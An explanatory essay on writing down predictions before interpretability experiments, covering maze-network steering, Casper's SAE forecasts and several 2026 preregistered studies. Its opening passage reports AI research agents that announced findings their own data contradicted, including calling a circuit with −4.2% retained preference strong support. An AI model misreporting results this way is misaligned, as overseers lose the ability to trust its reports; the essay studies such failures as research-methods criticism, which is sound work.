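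One replication used the same task of choosing between Mary and John. The agent kept only the circuit it had identified and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. The result was −4.2%, which means the circuit alone slightly favored the wrong name. (This figure is unrelated to the 4.2% in the patching dispute.) The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorized the published conclusion during training.

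The agent was given a hypothesis and had to write a plan before running anything, but stating the expected finding in advance didn't stop it from announcing that finding regardless of the data. A decision rule such as "the circuit alone must keep at least 80% of the preference" would have made the contradiction obvious to anyone who compared the rule with the result, including the agent.

Another agent looked for the circuit that a model uses to handle unanswerable questions, this time with a control. Disabling the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling randomly chosen parts of the network, but the agent still presented the circuit as important. The human checker said only that the justification was insufficient, while the AI evaluator cited the 0.73 figure. A control is evidently not enough either if nobody has said beforehand what result would count against the claim.

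No prediction would have caught some of the errors. In a project on acronyms, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that its code used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full set was higher, at 0.72. A prediction of "at least 0.6" would have been correct in either case, and the evaluator found the discrepancy only by rerunning the analysis. In a project on how models handle several languages, a human checker noticed that a result presented as general came from a single translation task.

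Over 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These rates are a poor measure of how many findings were false, because Bai and colleagues counted an item as failed if any of three runs of the evaluator failed it, and the checklist covers minor faults such as repetitive code. A more relevant figure is the seven projects (23.3%) that drew conclusions without enough justification.

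The evaluator agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time. Versions that could read only the report, or could see the code but not run it, agreed with them about 45% of the time on average. The exact figures are uncertain because each project had one human judge, who also co-wrote the paper. Even so, the gap is a reason for readers of forum posts to be cautious, since they usually read the write-up and seldom run the code.

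### When two explanations both pass

Even a prediction that fails on a random network can fit rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. Two units, A and B, each copy the same input, which is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher predicts that A alone can reproduce the network's behaviour, switches off B, and is right. A colleague who makes the same prediction about B is also right. The two might then publish different circuits, each supported by a successful prediction.

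Finding out that the network uses both units requires intervening on each separately. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which wouldn't happen if A had no influence. The same happens with B, so only the explanation that includes both units fits the results.

If Lin and Liu's audit is a fair guide, published interpretability papers seldom include a test that could have shown an assumption behind their causal claim to be false. Of the ten prominent papers they examined, none had a full test, and three, including the paper by Makelov and colleagues, had a partial one. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and a single person classified them, so the count isn't an estimate for the whole field. They also had two people classify 30 papers, but only from titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show what the researchers tested in the main text.

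In the date project, the researcher could test "layer 9 stores the starting year" in the same way, by replacing the layer's contribution with its average over many sentences. If the model depends on layer 9 for the year, it should often continue with a number that is too low. If other layers also carry the year, most of its answers should stay above 32, even though patching layer 9 had changed them.

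## Two public sets of predictions in alignment blog posts

Two well-documented sets of interpretability predictions come from forums about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In 2023 Alex Turner, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer recorded predictions while they studied a network that solves mazes. In May 2024 Stephen Casper predicted what Anthropic's next paper on SAEs would contain. In both cases, the public record is complete enough for readers to compare the predictions with the results.

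### A network trained to find cheese

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had already trained the maze network. It takes a small picture of a whole maze as input and steers a simulated mouse through the maze, which contains one piece of cheese. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right, and the network learned to reach it nearly every time. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a network that did well in training pursues a different goal in unfamiliar situations.

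Turner's team worked from shard theory, which holds that a trained network has several goals, and that each becomes more influential in situations like those in which it earned rewards. The mouse might have one goal related to cheese and another related to the top-right corner. The main alternative was that the network pursues a single objective everywhere.

Each member of the team recorded predictions throughout the project to limit hindsight bias and to notice what they could foresee and what surprised them. After the first round of experiments, but before publishing the results, Turner (who posts as TurnTrout) invited forum readers to make predictions too, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. He told them he wouldn't think less of someone who predicted wrongly than of someone who never predicted.

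Turner also promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive or matched his hunches. He asked readers not to take publication as a hint that the methods had worked. The team kept this promise, and its March 2023 report included several results that had disappointed or confused the team. But Turner made the promise after the experiments, when he already knew roughly what he would be publishing. The promise would have been a stronger safeguard against selective reporting if he had made it before the first experiment.

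### What readers expected

The questionnaire began with open questions about the mouse's behaviour, followed by about fifteen statements for readers to assign credences to. Three statements described goals the network might have: a single objective that it "plans" over, several goals that different contexts activate, or something weirder than either. In the comments, four readers gave their credence for the single objective.

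| Reader | Single objective | Several goals | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | no number | 99% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| D | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Turner's team concluded that the network had not learned a single goal, as three of the four had expected. Scored against that conclusion, reader D's squared gap is 0.64 and reader A's is almost zero. But Turner had not defined what counts as a single objective, beyond saying that the network would plan over it "in some reasonable sense". In a later analysis, the team acknowledged that a simple but clever formula for the agent's values might still predict its behaviour.

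When asked whether the team would conclude that retraining the network was more promising than editing it, reader A answered "conclude what you want%". Reader A had noticed that the outcome depended on what the team decided to write as well as on the network.

Reader A also gave two answers to a question about whether the network would store something that steers the mouse in an obviously interpretable way. Reader A's credence was 99% if detecting the cheese in the early layers counted, and 15% if the question was about the inputs to the final layers. The team's clearest example was halfway through the network, which fits neither reading exactly. Turner may also have given away part of the answer in the question, by using the example of an activation that represents where the mouse is trying to go and redirects it when changed. The team was about to report an activation much like that.

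Other questions had clearer answers, such as whether the team could change some activations so that the mouse got the cheese much less often but still reached the top-right corner nearly as often as before. Three readers gave 70%, 66% and 50% credence to a reduction of at least 90%, and 55%, 60% and 25% to a reduction of at least 99%.

The team ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference between the two sets of activations, which they called the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations wherever the mouse was in the maze. They measured the effect at the decision square, where the route to the cheese leaves the route to the top right. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03, a reduction of 96%. That suggests a yes for the 90% threshold and a no for 99%. But the question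 was about getting the cheese, so even this answer depends on accepting a turn at one fork as a substitute.

The team worked out what the cheese vector did by making quick guesses that experiments could prove wrong. They first guessed that it represented a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more, but it had almost no effect. Grietzer suggested instead that subtracting it hid the cheese at one place in the picture. In that case, a vector from one maze should also work in another maze with cheese in the same place, and it often did. As a control, they added random numbers of similar size, which made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent but didn't turn it away from the cheese.

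### A prediction that weakened on a second look

Before the project began, Turner proposed an experiment to test whether the straight-line distance to the cheese would affect the mouse's behaviour after allowing for the length of the path. An agent that merely prefers rewards sooner should care only about the number of steps, since it can't walk through walls. Shard theory suggested that visual closeness would matter too, because the cheese had usually been close by when the network earned rewards for turning towards it.

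The team watched videos of the mouse and listed several ways to measure the distances between the fork, the cheese and the top right. They then fitted a logistic regression on 8,000 mazes to estimate the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese from these distances, and tested it on another 2,000. With four distances, it was right in 83.3% of the held-out mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that the mouse would get the cheese.

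| Distance | Coefficient | The team's later verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fork to cheese, straight line | −0.623 | Weak evidence |
| Fork to cheese, along the path | −1.084 | Strong evidence |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −2.786 | Strong evidence |
| Fork to top-right 5×5 block, straight line | +1.326 | Artefact |

A negative coefficient means that the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when the distance is greater. Turner's prediction apparently came true, and the team included it in the summary of its report. The fourth coefficient had the opposite sign from what the team expected. They had reasoned that the mouse would be less likely to choose the cheese at a fork far from the top right, because such a fork is less like the situations in which the mouse had earned rewards. They wrote that the result confused them.

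Grietzer also used the 2,000 held-out mazes to decide which distances to keep, so they were not a completely clean test. This probably raised the accuracy only slightly, because there were only about a dozen distances to choose from. A reader pointed out a more serious problem, that the distances are correlated. A fork that is a few steps from the cheese is usually also near it in a straight line, and the correlation between those two distances was 0.886. It is hard to tell from a regression which of two such measures matters, and even the signs of the coefficients can be misleading.

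The team therefore did a second analysis, fitting many combinations of distances to see which coefficients changed sign. The fourth distance now looked like an artefact. On its own, it predicted slightly worse than always guessing the more common outcome. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, the effect Turner had predicted in advance, had only weak support.

A regression on the three remaining distances was right 82.4% of the time. Dropping either measure of the distance from fork to cheese lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the regression could use the other instead. Dropping both lowered accuracy to 77.3%. In a separate batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance made no difference. Its coefficient kept the same sign in 200 random combinations of distances, so the effect may be real, but Turner said in hindsight that the effect should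 not have been a headline result.

Turner's advance prediction is a reason to think he didn't invent the hypothesis to fit the regression, though readers have to take his word for the timing. It didn't protect against correlated measures, which can make a false hypothesis look confirmed no matter how early it was written down. At first, the team also distrusted the regression when its result contradicted their expectations, but put its result in the summary when it matched them.

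One reader had asked in the comments on the questionnaire whether the team had tied its predictions to assumptions. The reader wanted them to write down what they expected if an assumption held and if it didn't. The reader argued that someone who knows only that a prediction failed has "quite a bit of freedom to explain the error away" and keep the assumptions they like best.

The straight-line prediction meets this standard because the rival account implied no effect. The prediction about the fourth distance came from similar reasoning about past rewards, but the team hadn't said what the opposite sign would mean for shard theory. When the opposite sign appeared, they blamed the regression. The second analysis suggests they were right to do so, but they still counted the successful prediction as support for shard theory without counting the failed one against it.

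Their expectations also made them slow to notice other goals. They had expected a cheese goal and a top-right goal, so when the mouse settled somewhere else, they dismissed those mazes as exceptions. They realized only shortly before publishing that the mouse's goals were more varied. If they had decided in advance how many exceptions would count against having just two goals, they might have noticed sooner.

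### The experiment without a prediction

By his own account, Turner was too excited to record a prediction before trying the experiment that produced the project's most striking result. A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations. Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected and noticed that channel 55 had positive activations where the cheese was. Turner had a hunch that moving those positive activations would change where the mouse went. When he set a single activation to about nine times its usual peak, the mouse often headed for the matching part of the maze.

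The lapse probably did little harm to the finding, which describes the mouse's behavior but doesn't explain it. But without a credence, nobody can tell how much the result should have changed Turner's mind about shard theory.

Five readers had given credences of 1%, 10%, 15%, 35% and 40% to a related claim, that in at least three quarters of mazes the team could easily steer the mouse to a range of places by editing at most 0.01% of the activations. One activation out of the layer's 32,768 is about 0.003%. All five readers thought the claim more likely false than true, and they may have been right. Steering worked reliably only towards the upper right, and the mouse could not be steered at all in one of the three random mazes that the team displayed. The report didn't measure how often steering worked, so it doesn't settle whether the claim was true.

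The team had picked out eleven channels by eye that seemed to track the cheese, and they hypothesized that these channels affect the mouse only by carrying information about where the cheese is. For a later test, they therefore expected that replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze would make almost no difference as long as the cheese was in the same place. As a control, they did the same to eleven other channels. The table shows the average change in the probabilities of the mouse's actions across 30 mazes.

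| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven "cheese" channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Turner thought these results were a bit weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true. The change with the cheese in the same place should have been close to zero, but it was 70% as large as the change with the cheese elsewhere, and larger than the change in the control. The team offered two explanations, that they had probably picked channels with large effects in general and that an average can hide big changes in a few important squares. They gave some evidence for the first by comparing channel 55 with one randomly chosen channel.

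Both explanations are plausible, but the team thought of them after seeing the numbers. They then called the resampling results, especially the visual ones, "pretty good evidence" for the hypothesis. The numbers suggest that these channels carry more information about the cheese's location than the others do, but they don't show that the channels carry nothing else. A decision rule, such as "the change with the cheese in the same place must be less than a quarter of the change with it elsewhere", would have separated the two claims.

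### Credences that changed, and a missing retrospective

Turner also published credences on whether simple activation edits like the cheese vector would work elsewhere, along with his revisions.

| Claim | Original | 4 March 2023 | 9 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They work on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| They do at least as well as a fancier edit from earlier research | 70% | 40% | 60% |
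| They can quickly change a language model's values without retraining | 60% | 35% | 65% |

He lowered the Atari and language-model credences because a few similar vectors had failed in the maze network, and raised them again mainly because of further results not in the report. Updating on new evidence is sensible, and the dates make the changes easy to follow, but anyone scoring the predictions has to choose which credence to use. If the Atari claim turned out to be true, the squared gap would be 0.25, 0.49 or 0.04, depending on the date.

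In 2024, after researchers had used this kind of edit to steer language models, Turner called the general idea his most successful prediction ever. He cited his original 60% for language models but not the 35% that followed it. Even at 60%, a correct prediction has a squared gap of 0.16, only modestly better than the 0.25 from answering 50%. His stronger evidence is that many colleagues were incredulous at the time, but nobody seems to have recorded their credences.

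TurnTrout told readers that the team would post its own answers to the questionnaire in a retrospective. No retrospective seems to have appeared, and the copy of the questionnaire on his website omits the promise. In reply to a comment on the results, he said he would have to revisit his recorded predictions to work out how much credit shard theory deserved, and that he had not yet done so carefully. The first report also omitted the probe results needed to answer one of the questions.

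Readers therefore know only the predictions that the team chose to mention, so nobody outside the team can calculate its Brier score or judge its calibration. The team may well have learned from its private records. But writing down predictions is also meant to prevent selective reporting of results, and the team could have reported its predictions selectively instead.

In a later discussion, a reader made a more precise and more successful prediction, that a version of the network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 area would reach the cheese more than 95% of the time. Turner replied with a graph from Langosco and colleagues' original study and congratulated the reader. Checking the prediction required no interpretation because it specified one network, one measure and one threshold.

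### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, which came out later that month. He judged that the paper did the first three things he listed and none of the others. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) describes one example from Anthropic's research, a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic used to make a chatbot mention the bridge in every response.

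| Prediction | Credence | Happened? | Points for the paper | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People check whether features look meaningful | 0.99 | Yes | +0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Turning hand-picked features up or down | 0.95 | Yes | +0.05 | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 0.80 | Yes | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tuning a model through an SAE, beating standard methods | 0.20 | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
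| Using an SAE to remove abilities not seen in its training data | 0.20 | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour seen in that data | 0.25 | No | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Finding and fixing a new fault not seen in that data | 0.05 | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Detecting anomalies | 0.15 | No | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Training the model to withstand disturbances to SAE features | 0.10 | No | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
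| Making arbitrary edits, not hand-picked ones | 0.05 | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| **Total** | **3.74** | **3** | **−0.74** | **0.2226** |

For each item with credence *p*, Casper gave the paper 1 − *p* points if it did the thing and subtracted *p* points if it didn't. The total therefore equals the number of things the paper did minus the number he expected, here 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. It measures how the paper compared with his expectations rather than how well he forecast. Someone who gave all ten items 30% would have given the paper zero points but had a Brier score of 0.21.

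Casper's Brier score was 0.2226 ÷ 10, or about 0.022. If his credences were exactly right, his expected score would be about 0.104, the average of *p* × (1 − *p*) over the ten items. He did better because everything he thought likely happened and nothing he thought unlikely did, which gave him the best score possible with those credences. If his credences were exactly right and the items were independent, this would happen about a quarter of the time. Ten predictions about one paper can't establish that he is well calibrated.

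Casper wrote that the paper had underperformed his expectations, and that he was starting to wonder how much Anthropic's interpretability research was about appearing safe rather than doing practical safety work. His score of three successes gives this little support, because if the items were independent, the number would typically fall within about one of the expected 3.74. His complaint that Anthropic had not compared SAEs with other methods doesn't depend on the score.

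The score also depended on how Casper interpreted his own predictions. A reader asked whether the paper's steering experiments counted as a practical task. Casper replied that they satisfied the third prediction but not the sixth, about fixing a harmful behaviour, because the examples were convenient and the paper didn't compare them with any other method. His original wording was less strict. He had written that such a fix would have to compete with screening the training data "in order to be useful", but not whether an uncompetitive fix would still count. If he had counted the experiments towards the sixth prediction, the paper's score would have risen to +0.26 and his Brier score would have worsened to 0.072.

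A "yes" on the Manifold prediction market question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* required researchers to publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within another year, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. The question's creator presumed that they hadn't, left a short time for objections, and settled it as "no" in June 2025. The result is weak evidence of how useful SAEs are, because even five or six of the ten would have led to a "no".

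### Which paper counts as the next one

Later in 2024 Casper published a second set, with eight predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Every item now required SAEs to be competitive with suitable existing methods, which removed the ambiguity about uncompetitive fixes. His credences, which add up to 1.65, were 60% for finding and fixing a harmful behaviour seen in the SAE's training data and between 10% and 20% for each of the other seven.

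Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that a team with a good result on any one item would probably publish it alone. The next paper might also report negative results, or not be about practical uses. Shah thought the credences should therefore add up to well under one. Tying the predictions to the "next SAE paper" made them depend on what a team considered enough for a publication, so Shah recommended predicting what would happen by a particular date instead.

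Casper answered that expecting 1.65 items from one paper didn't seem too crazy, though he agreed that Shah had a good point. Casper's credences support that point. If the items were independent, his credences implied a 52% chance that the next paper would achieve at least two of them and only a 13% chance that it would achieve none. Casper promised not to complain too much if the paper did only one thing and did it well.

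The publications that followed show why Shah was worried. *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques*, by Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, described improvements to Anthropic's SAE training. If those notes count as the next paper, they presumably achieved none of the eight, for a score of −1.65. If short technical notes don't count, a later candidate is Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which teams investigated a model that colleagues had trained to have a hidden objective. The teams' task was to find a problem, while Casper's 60% prediction also required fixing one.

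The result most directly relevant to Casper's predictions might not count under either reading. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Shah, describes what Google DeepMind's interpretability team found when it tested whether SAEs were useful for practical tasks. The team published its findings as informal snippets because it didn't consider them a good fit for a paper.

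Casper had also commented on a question that Neel Nanda posted on the forecasting site Metaculus. Nanda asked whether, within a year, someone would use SAEs or a similar method to beat simpler existing methods on a practical task. Forecasters put the chance at 63%, which Casper thought was too low.

Much of the later evidence pointed the other way, and some of it came from researchers working with Nanda. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that probes built on SAEs sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve performance. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers described these results as substantially more negative than those in their post from a few months earlier. Another researcher objected that there had never been a strong reason to expect interpretability to help with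 that task, so the failure was little evidence about SAEs in particular.

These studies don't settle Nanda's question. They tested whether SAEs help consistently, but one clear success on any practical task would be enough for a "yes". *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* accepts the negative results for detecting and steering known concepts, but argues that SAEs are still useful for discovering unknown ones. Someone who predicts that SAEs will "be useful" would have to say beforehand which of these uses counts.

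## Interpretability papers that fixed their predictions in advance

Nobody outside Turner's team can score its predictions, because the team never published the full list. Several papers from 2026, some on interpretability and some on how networks train, provide a more complete record. The researchers wrote down what they expected, usually with a numerical threshold for success, saved the file in a version-control system before the run, and later reported the outcomes, including failures. Most of the papers have one to three authors, a few of whom have no institutional affiliation, so the method is practical for people who write forum posts.

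### What a commit proves

Git, the most common version-control system, stores a project as a chain of commits. Each commit has a snapshot of the files, a date and a hash, which is a string that git computes from the snapshot and the previous commit's hash. Changing one digit in an old prediction changes that commit's hash and every later one, so anyone who copied a recent hash can tell whether the author has since altered an earlier prediction.

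The commit date is weaker evidence, because git takes it from the author's computer and the author can set it to anything. The author can also rebuild the chain of commits with new dates, as long as nobody else has a copy of the old one. Readers can trust the date only if someone else held the file or its hash at the time, for example if the author uploaded the commit to a public site or sent the hash to a timestamping service.

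Some authors acknowledge that no third party has confirmed when they wrote their predictions. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, describes its timestamps and hashes as local records, "not a third-party time stamp". *Layered Mutability* (2026), on AI agents that modify themselves, calls its own preregistration self-asserted until the files are in a public archive. The plan for the next study is to send a hash to a public timestamping service before the run.

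*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tests whether probes used as safety filters keep working after a developer updates the model. For the 88 registered predictions behind its claims, it compares when each prediction was committed with when the experiment was run. The commit came first for 83, but not for two, and the other three have no recorded run time. The authors also admit that they wrote two of their rules for classifying averages after the averages had been computed. The repository is private, so readers can't check these counts without asking for the server's log.

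*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) had a program to stop anyone from building or uploading the paper unless a preregistration file was older than the final experiment. The paper discloses that this program was never switched on, so only the commit dates support the order of events. Both pilot experiments were run, and both verdicts written, within about fifteen minutes one evening. When experiments are this fast, even a genuine date can't rule out an earlier trial run.

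A team could partly close this gap by picking its test prompts with a random number that a public service publishes after the commit. Nobody could have chosen those prompts in advance, though the team might already have tried very similar ones.

### A prediction that came out backwards

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, tested an idea about holonomy in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. Holonomy measures how much a space twists around a point. If someone carries an arrow from the north pole of a globe to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back to the pole without ever turning the arrow, it ends up pointing 90 degrees away from its original direction. Richards measured a similar rotation around tiny loops among the model's activations and divided it by the loop's area.

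Each SAE feature has a direction, and two directions define a plane in which to draw the loop. Richards predicted that planes built from two active features would have more holonomy than planes built from one active and one inactive feature. If so, holonomy might show where meaning is concentrated in the network.

The decision rule was in place before Richards inspected the measurements. A difference had to reach 25% to matter, which is ln 1.25, or about 0.223, on a logarithmic scale. The prediction was corroborated if the 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 0.223, falsified if it lay entirely below, and the result was inconclusive if the interval included 0.223. A fourth verdict, "undefined", covered comparisons that couldn't be made fairly.

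Across 390 text passages, the difference was −0.294, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.149, so the active planes had about a quarter less holonomy. The rule also falsified a second hypothesis, that holonomy grows with the size of the activation's component in the plane. The result for a third, that random planes would have the least holonomy and active planes the most, was undefined because the component sizes in the random planes were too different to allow a comparison.

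The rule made it impossible to present the result as a success, but it was designed to judge only the original prediction. A precise measurement of 5% more holonomy in the active planes would also have "falsified" that prediction. The rule also had no threshold for establishing a reversal. The matching threshold in the other direction is −0.223, a 20% reduction (dividing by 1.25 instead of multiplying by it). The interval would have to lie entirely below that, but it extends up to −0.149. The active planes clearly had less holonomy. Richards calls the reduction material, but by the study's own standard it remains open whether it was large enough to matter.

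Richards changed the plan once, before collecting the main data. The estimate used to choose the sample size was based on activations before a layer, but the SAE was for activations after it. Richards redid the estimate on passages reserved for pilot work and froze the plan again. The public history includes both versions.

Later checks that weren't in the plan raised doubts about what the instrument measures. Carrying directions round a loop distorts them as well as rotating them, and differences in this distortion explained about 40% of the variation in the gap between the two kinds of plane. The comparison planes also contained one active feature, so they weren't free of meaning. Richards leaves the cause open. Without the record, it would have been easy to decide that meaning ought to make the space smoother and to present the result as confirmation.

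### A failed measure and its replacement

An SAE sometimes uses one feature for fruit where a researcher would hope to find separate features for apples, bananas and pears. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this should happen. They assume that an SAE pays for its reconstruction error plus a price λ for each active feature. If *k* related concepts are present, separate features reproduce them exactly and cost λ*k*. A single shared feature costs only λ, but leaves an error of α²*k*, where α measures how much each concept differs from what they have in common. The shared feature is therefore at least as cheap when

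λ ≥ α²*k* ÷ (*k* − 1)

For example, the threshold is 0.4 with four concepts and α² = 0.3. Families with a higher threshold should be less likely to share a feature.

To test this on a real SAE, Zhang and colleagues took 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, and ran them through Pythia-160m. They measured sharing by how often the same feature was the most active for a family's members. They preregistered that a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower between threshold and sharing would be a pass, anything above −0.3 would falsify the prediction, and a value in between would be a partial result. The correlation was +0.41, which falsified the prediction.

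They traced much of the problem to family size. A feature in a family of ten has a one-in-ten chance of being the most active for a given word, compared with one in four in a family of four. Family size also enters the formula for the threshold. When they subtracted the chance level, the correlations fell almost to zero, which removed the evidence for the opposite of the theory but did not support the theory itself. A repeat on two sizes of Pythia, which they had committed to publishing whatever the result, gave +0.12 and +0.49.

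Zhang and colleagues then developed a new measure on the original families, based on how closely the SAE's directions match a family's shared direction and its individual members. They froze the procedure and applied it to families they had not yet scored. After controlling for family size, the correlation was −0.605 across 75 families at layer 6 and −0.914 across 41 families at layer 11. None of 500 random regroupings of the words gave as strong a correlation.

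This is a legitimate way to recover from a failed prediction, because the researchers chose the measure without using the new families. The evidence still covers less than the theory does, since they tested all the families on the same model and had chosen a different way to compute the shared direction at each layer. At layer 11, the method they used at layer 6 didn't clearly beat the random regroupings (p = 0.108). The layer 6 result would also have only just met the original threshold of −0.6.

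The abstract reports both successful correlations but omits the +0.41. The methods, the limitations and an appendix describe this failure thoroughly, but someone who reads only the abstract would think the theory had passed its first test.

### Six predictions for each of five models

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied language models that do a long calculation correctly except for one wrong plus or minus sign. They wanted to know where the network determines the sign, and whether changing the activations there would correct it. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers and set the pass marks, and kept 2,253 others for the final test.

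For each of five models, the researchers froze a plan with six predictions. In most plans, they predicted that the sign is settled late in the network, that certain layers push towards it, that one direction separates plus from minus, that removing this direction weakens the wrong sign, that the same signal affects correct answers in a stated way, and that a stronger edit flips wrong signs while a random direction does nothing. They uploaded each plan before running that model's held-out cases.

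The table shows the last prediction, for errors in calculating determinants, at the strongest dose.

| Model | Share of errors that had to flip | Share that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | At least 5% | 27.3% |
| Mistral | At least 20% | 57.5% |
| Phi | At most 10% | 4.1% |
| Llama | No minimum | 43.6% |
| Qwen | No minimum | 24.0% |

Phi is the most interesting case because it settled the sign late in the network more consistently than any other model, yet the edit hardly affected it, as the plan had predicted. The researchers may already have seen the edit fail on Phi in the first 1,000 cases, so they were probably predicting that a known failure would recur, which is easier than predicting one from theory.

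The edit also flipped correct minus signs. In Llama, it broke 131 of the 138 correct answers with a minus at the relevant place and none of the 72 with a plus. The direction therefore represents "minus" rather than "mistake". A team that had predicted only that the edit would flip wrong minus signs would have been right, and might have announced that it had found the source of the errors.

Agarwal and colleagues report that 23 of 29 predictions held, five narrowly missed and one clearly missed. The thirtieth had no pass mark, because they withdrew it before measuring anything. Some of the scoring is debatable:

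- Llama's result in the table counts as a success, although the researchers added that test after freezing the plan and label it exploratory.
- Mistral and Phi each passed the first prediction on one task and narrowly missed it on the other. Mistral's plan made this a near-miss and Phi's made it a success.
- Plus and minus came out in the wrong order at the main layers in both Gemma and Qwen, which counted as a near-miss for Gemma and a miss for Qwen.

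Leaving out the exploratory test and scoring Phi like Mistral changes the total only slightly, from 79% to 75% (21 of 28).

A discrepancy about Gemma's layers is more serious. The appendix on preregistration says the plan named layers 55 and 58, and the held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60. The main text says the researchers had already fixed 58 and 60 using the first batch. The 18 flips behind the only successful prediction about Gemma also match a run that another appendix places at layers 58 and 60. The plans are in a public repository, so readers can check which account is right.

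### Results that are neither yes nor no

Researchers often score an SAE by asking a language model whether marked words in a passage fit a feature's description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that the number of marks can reveal the answer. In stored tests of GPT-2 small, passages averaged 3.6 marks when the feature was inactive and 1.9 when it was active. A rule that only counted marks was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage, compared with 83.8% for the language models. Applying this rule requires knowing how many marks the inactive passages carried.

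Chen then found a rule that scored 90.5% without that information. Because this rule came from looking at the data, Chen froze it and preregistered a test on 500 other features. It scored 90.2%, against 84.4% for the language models. On 27 tests of a Gemma model, the rule's advantage was 4.4 percentage points, with an interval from −13.4 to 17.1, and Chen reports the question as unresolved.

Another preregistered test did not show that a related flaw, in how the passages are cropped, changes which features score highest. Chen therefore concludes that we can learn little about the descriptions from the level of these scores, but does not claim that published rankings are wrong. The test also did not show that the rankings are sound, though someone who had allowed only for a yes or no answer might have concluded that they were.

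Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, also planned for results they couldn't score. They trained a small model that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", but in some runs later stopped. To find out why, they edited the training text so that "she" appeared less often after girls' names. They had planned to void any result where the edit also damaged unrelated abilities. This happened in two of three runs at the middle dose of this edit, so they left the affected prediction unscored, although it would otherwise have counted as a success. All seven predictions they scored about which rules survive and about removing the evidence for a rule held. At least three other predictions failed, one by 0.008.

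### What the tallies can show

Three papers have longer lists of predictions but are less closely related to interpretability. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) studies what goes wrong inside a model made by merging others. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) studies whether repeating the same training texts makes a model's reasoning fragile. *LawKAN* (Mishchenko and Gavrilin, 2026), which is unrelated to interpretability, presents a network layer for combining rotations and tests it on robot arms.

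| Paper | Authors | Predictions | Held | Failed | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richards | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 undefined |
| Zhang and colleagues, original measure | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 3 | 29 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| Zhu, original study | 1 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 3 split |
| Sheikh, original experiments | 1 | 70 | 50 | 17 | 3 unreadable |
| Sheikh, added in revision | 1 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
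| Mishchenko and Gavrilin | 2 | 130 | 83 | 29 | 14 right in direction only, 4 other |

The failures show that these authors were willing to publish failed predictions. The share of predictions that held doesn't show how good their judgement was, because that share also depends on how difficult the predictions were. One of Zhu's successful predictions was that every numerical check on the code would pass. Sheikh predicted much the same effect for several models, so one fact about repetition could make several predictions succeed. Only 5 of Sheikh's 44 original predictions about mathematics failed, compared with 12 of 26 in a more exploratory set about arithmetic puzzles.

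Measuring calibration requires credences, and among the papers in the table only Zhu lists them beside the outcomes. Nine of the 14 predictions have both a numerical credence and a clear outcome. Their credences imply 5.3 successes, and five held, so Zhu was not noticeably overconfident. The Brier score is 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would give, because all the credences were between 45% and 70%. One more prediction, at 70%, was half right. The score becomes 0.227 if that one counts as a success and 0.267 if it counts as a failure. The other four had a credence of "high" instead of a number, so they can't be scored. Two of them held and two were split.

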